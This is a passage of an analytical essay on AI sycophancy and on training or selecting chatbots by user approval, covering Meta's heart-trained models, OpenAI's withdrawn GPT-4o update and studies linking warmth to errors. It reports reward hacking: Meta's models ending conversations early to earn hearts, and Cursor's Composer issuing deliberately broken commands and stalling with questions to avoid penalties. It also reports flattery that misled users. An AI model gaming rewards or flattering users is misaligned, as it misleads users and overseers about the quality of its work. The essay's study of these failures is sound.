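Low checkability can't be the whole explanation. Users often find advice about health, careers and money hard to check too, and those topics made up 64% of the conversations. Relationships made up 12% and had a sycophancy rate of 25%, so they account for about 3 of the 9 percentage points. Even if the other 6 points all came from health, careers and money, the average rate for those topics would be only about 9%. Spirituality contributed some of those points, so the true average must be lower. Health, careers and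 money may differ from faith and relationships because doctors and accountants have established knowledge that an assistant can rely on, even if the user can't judge it.

Emotion is another possible cause. Anthropic's researchers report that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback explains very little by itself, because at those rates a topic with 21% pushback would have a sycophancy rate of 10.9%, compared with 10.4% for a topic with 15%. Nearly all of the excess sycophancy in relationship conversations must come from something else, such as distress, one-sided accounts, or pushback that is harder to resist when the user is upset.

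Anthropic's figures can't separate these causes, because the topics differ in all these ways at once. Comparing questions within a topic would help. A frightened patient's question about a test result is emotional but has an answer, while a mild disagreement about how to split the chores involves little emotion and has no settled answer.

The figures also depend on how much agreement another Claude model treated as appropriate for a spiritual belief, so some of the 38% may reflect that model's standards. They measure Claude's behaviour, not users' preferences, so they can't show that users reward agreement more on these topics.

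Users seem less worried about errors in personal advice than in health or legal advice. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question and 77% about a legal one, but only 58% about a question on relationships and family. Some may feel they can judge personal advice for themselves, and others may not be looking for a correct answer.

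In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, and the topic made no detectable difference. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. People who chose the sycophantic one because it understood them would probably have made the same choice even if they could have checked its advice.

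## What happened when companies trained and chose models on user approval?

Meta and OpenAI have both described what happened when they trained chatbots on user approval. Meta trained versions of its chatbot to get heart reactions from users and compared them in a controlled experiment. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, released the new version to everyone and withdrew it within days. Both companies' tests suggested that users liked the new models better, but neither published figures on whether users were getting more correct answers.

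### Meta's hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Companies more often train on the votes of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators may not want what ordinary users want, and so trained on hearts as well.

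They chose hearts partly because users who gave hearts tended to come back. They compared new users' feedback on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later.

| First-day feedback | Odds of returning, for a ten-point rise in its rate |
|---|---|
| Hearts | × 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | × 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | × 0.93 |

The odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. If 40% of users normally return, multiplying their odds by 1.08 raises the share to about 42%.

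These figures are correlations. Han and colleagues adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but hearts were not assigned at random. Lonely users may give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the chatbot writes. Or good answers may both earn hearts and bring users back. Training a model to earn hearts would improve retention only in the second case.

The link between hearts and returning is also weak given how rare hearts are. Meta's model most strongly optimized for hearts raised the share of messages with hearts from 0.1% to 0.128%, a rise of 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, that rise would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. The true effect could be larger if each heart represents many satisfied users who never leave one, but the regression can't measure that.

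Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts in the training examples to 10%. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first one higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of .95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests.

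The reward model predicted approval well but seemed poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It gave high scores to farewells and to emotional, encouraging language, such as a pep talk telling someone that the thug life needn't be their whole story. It sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals of unsafe requests, because users seldom reward refusals. It had learned mostly about pleasantness, even though users had given some of the hearts in its training data to factual answers they seemed to think were correct.

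In the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as predicted from annotators' votes, and 0.3 on safety. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
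|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Violations on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is well supported, but the 9.7% rise is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

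Han and colleagues report the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between reward scores are meaningful. If the scores follow the usual Bradley-Terry scale, the drop of 0.07 at the lower weight is slight, and means that annotators would prefer the original version about 52% of the time. The drop of 0.25 at the higher weight is noticeable, and raises that figure to about 56%. Han and colleagues think some loss is unavoidable, because training that goes towards hearts can't also go towards helpfulness.

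The helpfulness score is itself a prediction of what annotators would like, so it can't replace a measure of accuracy. Han and colleagues report no accuracy or retention figures for the three versions, although retention was one of their reasons for choosing hearts.

The versions trained on hearts changed most visibly in tone. They were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The experiment shows that training on approval can make a chatbot warmer. The researchers didn't measure agreement, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the chatbot also sided with users more often.

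The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so the models learned to say goodbye too soon. One user greeted the chatbot and got a reply saying how nice it had been to chat. When another typed gibberish, the version trained most strongly to earn hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

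Han and colleagues suspected that a chatbot that keeps ending conversations could collect hearts in the short term at the expense of long-term use. They suggested counting hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, but left that for later work.

### OpenAI's thumbs

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model prolong conversations too much. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

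An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal, but 0.5 higher on the predicted thumbs rating. If that rating has a weight of 0.2, it adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's relative score, and the honest answer wins. At a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 0.05, so another small change that favors flattery could reverse the result. At 0.5, the flattering answer wins, and training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI doesn't give the real weights.

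OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was absurdly flattering. It also encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive plans. By Sunday, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and started restoring an older version on Monday.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out new models by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could check their impression. The company released the update because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

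Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave more details in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test of those finalists, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and did too much to prolong conversations.

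The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had noticed the problem before release but gave it too little weight because nobody had measured it.

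Because OpenAI compared versions in an A/B test, HH probably did bring people back more often, but that doesn't prove that flattery was the reason. The engineers were also trying to improve the model's science and coding skills and its memory. Users may return to an assistant that remembers their projects even if it never compliments them. The published accounts don't report how much higher the return rate was or how long OpenAI measured it.

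HH's success in testing is also a little surprising, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants gave lower ratings to an unusually agreeable chatbot. HH's other improvements may have made up for its flattery. The flattery may also have annoyed people only after they had seen it many times or after others had mocked it online. Or perhaps most users liked HH and a vocal minority hated it. The people who complained were not a random sample, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the average user disliked the model.

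In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But HH had also won on daily return, which covers a longer period than a thumbs-up. Measuring over days evidently did not expose the problem, though measuring over months might have.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted at the time that the last couple of updates had been sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding.

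### Choosing a release can have the same effect as training

OpenAI could have pushed ChatGPT towards flattery even without training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because choosing releases by A/B test is also a form of optimisation. Each new version differs from the last in many ways, some of them unintended. If the company keeps only the versions that bring more users back, the traits that bring them back will accumulate over successive releases. This process is similar to natural selection, and to reinforcement learning in which each update gets a reward of 1 if retention rises and 0 if it falls.

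Making an assistant more useful should improve retention, but it is difficult to do. It may be easier to make the assistant agree more, end each answer with another question, or hide its uncertainty so that users don't try a competitor. An A/B test that measures only how many users return can't distinguish these changes from an improvement in usefulness.

Suppose a company tests five versions of an assistant at a time and releases the one with the best retention, which it can measure perfectly. Suppose also that usefulness and agreeableness vary independently among the versions and affect retention equally. The released version will, on average, be about 0.8 standard deviations more useful and 0.8 standard deviations more agreeable than a typical candidate, even though nobody set out to make it more agreeable. If the typical candidate is as agreeable as the model it replaces, ten such releases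 would make the assistant about eight standard deviations more agreeable. That could still be a small change if the candidates are very similar.

There is good reason to doubt that choosing which versions to release has shaped assistants much so far. Each decision gives the company only one yes or no about thousands of small differences. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and April 2025, so it made few such decisions. Training on votes uses far more information, because every vote concerns a particular response.

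Selection can still add to the effect of training. If a company trains its candidates partly on user approval, some will be more agreeable than others, and choosing among them by A/B test can then favor the most agreeable. This may be what happened with HH. It first had to pass tests of intelligence and safety, which limited the damage, but only in the qualities they measured, and they didn't measure sycophancy.

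Repeated A/B tests can also become biased because they include only people who still use the product. Suppose that 60 of 100 users prefer an agreeable assistant and 40 prefer a blunt one. The company releases the agreeable version, and 20 of the users who preferred the blunt one leave. In the next test, 60 of the remaining 80 users prefer the agreeable version, so its share rises from 60% to 75% even though nobody has changed their mind.

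### How companies have used these signals since

OpenAI reduced sycophancy once it measured it. According to *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, the company ran targeted tests and found sycophancy in 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers and in under 6% of answers from GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they depend on what it counts as sycophantic.

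The new model was less popular with some users, who found it cold. Some remained so attached to GPT-4o that they objected when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included the goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

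That goal gave OpenAI's staff a reason to make ChatGPT more likeable, but it doesn't show that they made it more sycophantic. They could also have attracted users with better answers or new features. Turley also mentioned intense competition in the message, so the model's manner may not have been the main reason for the company's concern.

In a "code red" memo in December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Using such signals had already raised the number of daily users. Someone who had worked on the model told the reporters that the increase was "wow", not merely statistically significant.

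Many of the signals came from users' votes in paired comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these votes did not improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees had warned that relying too much on the votes could make the model unsafe.

This is the closest any published account of ChatGPT comes to separating likeability from competence. More people used the model, but it improved little on difficult problems. The evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous and give no figures, and the tests measure ability on hard questions, not how often ChatGPT is right about everyday ones, such as a question about a lease. The result also doesn't suggest that training on votes made the model worse at science or reasoning.

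Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman also argued in his memo that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, the ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, the ranking's voters tended to favour the more agreeable answer. A company aiming for first place therefore has some reason to make its model more agreeable, although accuracy also helps.

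ChatGPT was growing again by early 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that Altman told employees it was growing by more than 10% a month. The report does not link the growth to user signals, and OpenAI had released new models in the meantime.

OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention and cares more about whether they accomplish what they came to do than about how long they stay. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it considers a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits can be a sign of usefulness, but users also returned more often to HH.

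In 2026, OpenAI described a way to test models on real conversations without measuring user approval, so a model gains no advantage by being charming. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply. An automatic system then labelled the new replies for behaviour relevant to safety. OpenAI used the same approach to estimate how often GPT-5.5 produced disallowed content.

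Cursor, which makes a coding tool, went further than OpenAI in training on users' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company turns programmers' reactions to its Composer model into rewards. Cursor can release a newly trained version as often as every five hours, after checking that the model hasn't got worse on a set of coding tests. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the programmers' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

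Whether programmers keep a model's edit should reveal more about its competence than a heart reaction does, because programmers can run the code and usually have to live with the result. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Their argument doesn't cover cases where users want secure code and wrongly believe they have it.

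Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. When a task looked too hard, it sometimes issued a deliberately broken command to avoid a penalty, because Cursor was discarding those examples. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A programmer might mistake those questions for carefulness. Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, so Cursor changed the reward.

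Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as models take on longer tasks, but also more informative, because programmers will judge finished work.

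## Would users leave an assistant that is pleasant but wrong?

A company that trains its assistant on user approval can hope that users will correct any mistakes by leaving. Wrong answers waste time and money. Someone who loses a deposit because an assistant misread her lease should trust it less, try a competitor and stay with whichever does better. If enough users do this, a charming assistant that is often wrong will eventually retain fewer of them. OpenAI relies on a version of this argument when it treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

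*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. A company that looked only at activity would have kept the bug, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend measuring how often each person comes back to search, since satisfied users return more often.

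Users come back less often when quality drops, but the change is slow. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, report an experiment on 2.2 million users of a large search engine. For 47 days, about half of them got results from an older, worse ranking system. Their visits rose for the first three days and then fell, and the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Song and colleagues did not find that more people abandoned the search engine altogether, but people who saw clearly worse results came back up to 20% less often. They also used it for easier tasks, with the share of their searches for a known website, such as Facebook, rising by about a quarter.

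A person who searches for her email page and gets an encyclopedia article knows at once that the search failed. The tenant doesn't know her assistant failed, so we should expect her to react even more slowly, if at all.

### From an error to a lost user

An error reduces return visits only if the user discovers it, blames the assistant and switches. To see how much depends on discovery, suppose a company makes its assistant more pleasant, and the change causes five extra errors per user (all numbers here are invented). Users blame the assistant for half of the errors they discover. Each time they blame it, there is a 10% chance that they switch to a competitor.

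users lost per 100 = 100 × 5 × discovery rate × 0.5 × 0.1 = 25 × discovery rate

The company loses about 2.5 users in 100 if users discover 10% of the errors, and about 18.5 if they discover 80%. Suppose the pleasant manner persuades three more users in 100 to stay. Some such gain is plausible, since OpenAI's users returned more often to HH, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study expected to return to an adviser that affirmed them.

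| Errors discovered | Discovered errors blamed on the assistant | Users lost per 100 | Users gained per 100 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 80% | 50% | up to 20 | 3 | down by up to 17 |
| 80% | 10% | up to 4 | 3 | down by up to 1 |

With these numbers, the pleasant version keeps more users only if they discover fewer than 12% of its errors. They would probably discover far more than that when asking about a recipe or a broken printer, so the pleasant version would lose more users than the other, as the argument predicts. They might not discover that many when asking what a lease means.

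An agreeable assistant can also make users less likely to blame it for the errors they discover. This seems to have happened with several students in Bo and colleagues' study, who blamed poor results on their own questions. In the last row of the table, users discover 80% of errors but blame the assistant for only a tenth of those, so the loss from errors barely outweighs the gain from pleasantness.

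People enjoy a pleasant manner from the first conversation, but they may not discover an error until months later. Suppose users will eventually discover 80% of the errors, but make only a tenth of those discoveries before an A/B test ends. The test will show two users lost and three gained, so the company will release a version that later loses it up to 20 users.

The model also assumes that users who switch find something better. If every competing assistant makes the same errors, each company gains about as many disappointed users as it loses, and none is under pressure to improve. On the other hand, the model treats all errors as equally bad. A tenant who owes a year's rent because of an error is far more likely to leave than the 10% figure suggests, and she may also tell her friends about it.

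### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

No published experiment seems to have measured all three steps with an AI assistant. The closest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, May 2026). In the choice study already described, 54.6% of 500 participants preferred the sycophantic assistant to a neutral or a challenging one. These participants tended to value feeling understood and having an easy conversation. They were not detectably more or less likely than the other participants to say that their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice.

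In a separate study, 391 participants discussed a personal problem and then rated either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant on four kinds of support. The sycophantic one scored higher on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), on recognising participants' strengths (0.73) and on making them feel certain about what to do (0.39). It did not score detectably higher on information, meaning practical advice and new perspectives (0.07).

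These results fit the taste account better than the inference account. If participants had taken agreement as a sign of competence, they should have rated the sycophantic assistant's information higher too. Instead, they seem to have enjoyed feeling understood and chosen the assistant that made them feel that way. They may not have expected to want this. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked another 228 people what they would look for, they valued emotional support and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI. As with the managers Casciaro and Lobo questioned, people's stated preferences may be a poor guide to their choices.

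In the three-week study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to a group with no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal topics, which were designed around doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic approval might do harm. This made the study a reasonable test of whether users gradually learn to distrust an assistant that approves of everything.

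There was no sign that users would leave. Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant over the weeks, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. Those with the neutral assistant also felt more understood over time, but they started from a lower level and the increase was slower. Participants with the sycophantic assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice.

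That last result complicates the taste account. "Helpful" can mean comforting, but people who intend to act on advice presumably think it is sound, so they may be inferring competence from agreement as well as enjoying it. A user who makes that inference sees less reason to check the advice and discovers fewer errors, but she should leave once she realizes her mistake. A user who comes back for the company may stay even if she knows about the errors.

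Participants with the sycophantic assistant also ended up less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend detectably less time with others. But in a further study of 592 people, participants felt more strongly that they had talked a problem through enough after a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant. This could make users less likely to find out that the assistant's advice was bad, because a friend is often the person who points it out.

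The study can't show whether people would have kept using the assistant by choice, because participants earned a bonus for finishing all 12 conversations. About 84% of those with an assistant finished, and drop-out did not differ detectably between the three versions. Three weeks is also a short time for bad personal advice to cause trouble, and participants could rarely have known which advice was bad.

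### What users did when ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT's users have complained about both too much flattery and too little. In April 2025, they mocked HH, a version of the chatbot, for its praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the answer that it had potential. In August, users complained that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, was too cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author had relied on GPT-4o's warmth through anxiety and depression. OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, which set off larger protests.

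In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the August protest, which users organised on X under the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. One user didn't care whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes", and apparently saw it as similar to Casciaro and Lobo's competent jerk.

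Users probably protested for several reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. But some of the people whose posts Lai read found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable on complex professional tasks, and they may have been right about their own work. OpenAI acknowledged that some subscribers needed time to move creative projects to another model. Other users objected mainly to losing a choice. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language.

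Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, and 28% the lack of an equal alternative. (A post could count towards two reasons.) The 31% doesn't separate users who liked the model's style from those who valued the quality of its responses. A language model sorted the posts, so the exact shares are uncertain.

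Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service. Lai offers an explanation based on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, in which dissatisfied customers can either leave or stay and complain. People who thought their companion was inseparable from GPT-4o could not take it to a competitor, so complaining was the only way to get it back. But anyone who had moved to Gemini had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so the posts can't show how many people left.

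The number of protesters was also small. Wu's posts came from only 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each, and Lai's came from 381. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates GPT-4o's following because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Subscribers also had to select the old model themselves, and Wu notes that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became emotional.

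The people who complained in April were probably not the same people who complained in August. When a company changes an assistant's manner, users who liked the old one have more reason to write than those who prefer the new one. Futurism's *What Obsession?* reports that OpenAI's Nick Turley took the Reddit comments as a sign of how polarised users are.

A survey would reach more than the vocal users, but even in a randomised test it can mislead if answering is optional. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) explains that the version people receive can affect whether they reply. Suppose 60 of every 100 users are satisfied with each of two versions. With the plain version, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to reply, so the survey correctly shows 60% satisfaction. With the charming version, 20% of satisfied users reply but only 10% of dissatisfied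 users do. That gives 12 satisfied replies and 4 dissatisfied ones, so satisfaction appears to be 75%.

Usage figures don't have this problem, because they include people who never post or answer surveys. Fortune (2026) reports estimates from the data company Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. The estimates don't show why ChatGPT's share fell, and the market was growing, so ChatGPT didn't necessarily lose users.

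According to Apptopia figures in Grant's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?*, Americans' daily use of the ChatGPT app peaked at 28 minutes on 30 July 2025, a week before GPT-5 was released, and had fallen to 20.5 minutes by late October. GPT-5's colder tone may not explain the fall, because Google and Meta released popular image and video tools in the same weeks, and any comparison that starts from a record day is likely to show a fall. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* puts use of the app at 17 minutes a day in November, about 6% more than in March.

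TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* also reports that American users were opening the app fewer times a day, but fewer of them were abandoning it. Shorter and less frequent visits may therefore reflect fading curiosity or quicker answers more than dissatisfaction. The Bing bug showed that people sometimes spend longer on a product because it works badly.

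None of these figures separates users who left because of wrong answers from those who left because of the assistant's manner. Use of ChatGPT grew during the flattering updates of early 2025, which is some evidence that flattery did not drive people away quickly. But those updates also improved the model in other ways.

### Users who left over errors are missing from the data

Repeated A/B tests can favour agreeable assistants because users who prefer bluntness have already left. This survivorship bias can also hide errors. If errors drove some users away, fewer of those who remain will have noticed errors, so the assistant will look better than it is.

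Because of this bias, later errors can also drive away a smaller share of users. Suppose 200 of an assistant's 1,000 users check its answers carefully and discover 80% of its errors, while the other 800 discover 10%. The average discovery rate is 24%. At the rates assumed earlier, a pleasant version with five extra errors would lose about six users in 100 and gain three, so the company would reject it. Now suppose that all the careful users have already left over earlier mistakes. The discovery rate falls to 10%, and the same version would lose 2.5 users in 100 and gain three, so the company would release it, even though the errors are just as frequent and harmful as before.

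A single A/B test can avoid some of this bias if the company counts everyone who started the test, including those who never came back, because their departures then lower the retention figure. The bias appears when the company analyses ratings only from people who are still active, or starts a new test on the remaining users. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models the second case for services that recommend content. As different kinds of users arrive and leave at different rates, the results of an A/B test can become misleading about how a new version will do in the long run.

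Running tests for longer would catch more delayed discoveries, but Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that survivorship bias and unstable cookies can distort long tests. Cookies are small files that websites use to recognise a browser, so someone who clears them looks like one lost user and one new one. Requiring people to log in reduces this problem, though people can still have several accounts.

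### Other reasons to come back

People also return to assistants for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers or a pleasant manner. They may be in the habit of opening one app, or have paid for a year in advance. An assistant that remembers a user's projects and preferences is harder to leave, because a competitor would have to learn them from scratch. At work, the employer often chooses the assistant, so an employee who opens ChatGPT every morning may have no other approved option. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that business and university accounts move to the newest models automatically, with access to older ones only for a limited time.

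These causes make it hard to compare retention between companies or from year to year. In an A/B test, where random assignment balances them across the versions, they mainly shrink the differences between versions. If 60% of users can't easily leave, an error that would have driven away ten people drives away four, and a charming manner that would have kept three keeps about one. The company then needs a larger test to detect either effect.

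Users can also keep using an assistant but stop trusting it with anything important. *Why Searchers Switch* cites earlier work suggesting that 70% of people who search the web use more than one search engine. Grant reports that a small but growing share of ChatGPT users also used Perplexity, an AI search tool. A tenant who has caught her assistant in a mistake might ask a competitor about her next lease, then return to the first assistant that evening to chat. If the company counts only whether she came back, it will record the pleasant assistant as a success.

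Frequent use also doesn't show that an assistant is good for its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or distressed may have turned to ChatGPT more often. Either way, they would have appeared among the most loyal users in the company's usage figures.

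## Can an assistant be warm without being less accurate?

The tenant with the lease would do best with an assistant that is both pleasant and accurate. If companies can build one, she doesn't have to choose between the two, and the remedy for misleading charm is a better assistant. If warmth itself causes errors, a company that trains on ratings has to give up some accuracy to be liked. Even if warmth doesn't change the answers, it could still do harm by making wrong ones harder to notice.

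### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth causes errors. They used GPT-4o and four open models of different sizes, all from 2024. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style, and trained each model to imitate the new replies.

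*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the rewriting instructions, which required GPT-4o to leave every fact unchanged but also to reassure users, validate their feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. Validating someone's feelings doesn't require agreeing with their claims, but a model that learns to validate feelings might also learn to agree with claims.

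The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with definite answers: 500 each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm models did worse on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models say the claim that coughing prevents heart attacks is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

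Ibrahim and colleagues also added a remark to each question, such as a comment that the user felt low or a wrong guess at the answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
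| The question and a wrong guess | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong guess and an emotion | 12.1 |

The 10-to-30-point rise in the abstract is larger than most of these averages and presumably comes from particular models under the hardest conditions.

The gap was 7.4 points when users offered no guess and 11 points when they guessed wrongly. That increase is consistent with warm models being more sycophantic. But about two-thirds of the gap was there without a guess, so most of the extra errors weren't agreement with a belief the user had stated, although a question about coughing and heart attacks may imply one.

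On standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A company that ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the gap, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations, but with blunt, unemotional replies. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth, not the retraining itself, probably caused the errors.

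### Was it the warmth or the retraining?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that conclusion. Retraining can make a model worse at anything the new examples don't cover, whatever their tone. Training a cold version doesn't fully test for this, because a blunt style might itself improve accuracy and hide the damage. Shi and colleagues therefore added the missing control, a model trained on the original replies with no change of tone.

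They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. Across the three models and the three question sets that both teams used, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the unchanged replies and 5.9 points after training on warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss.

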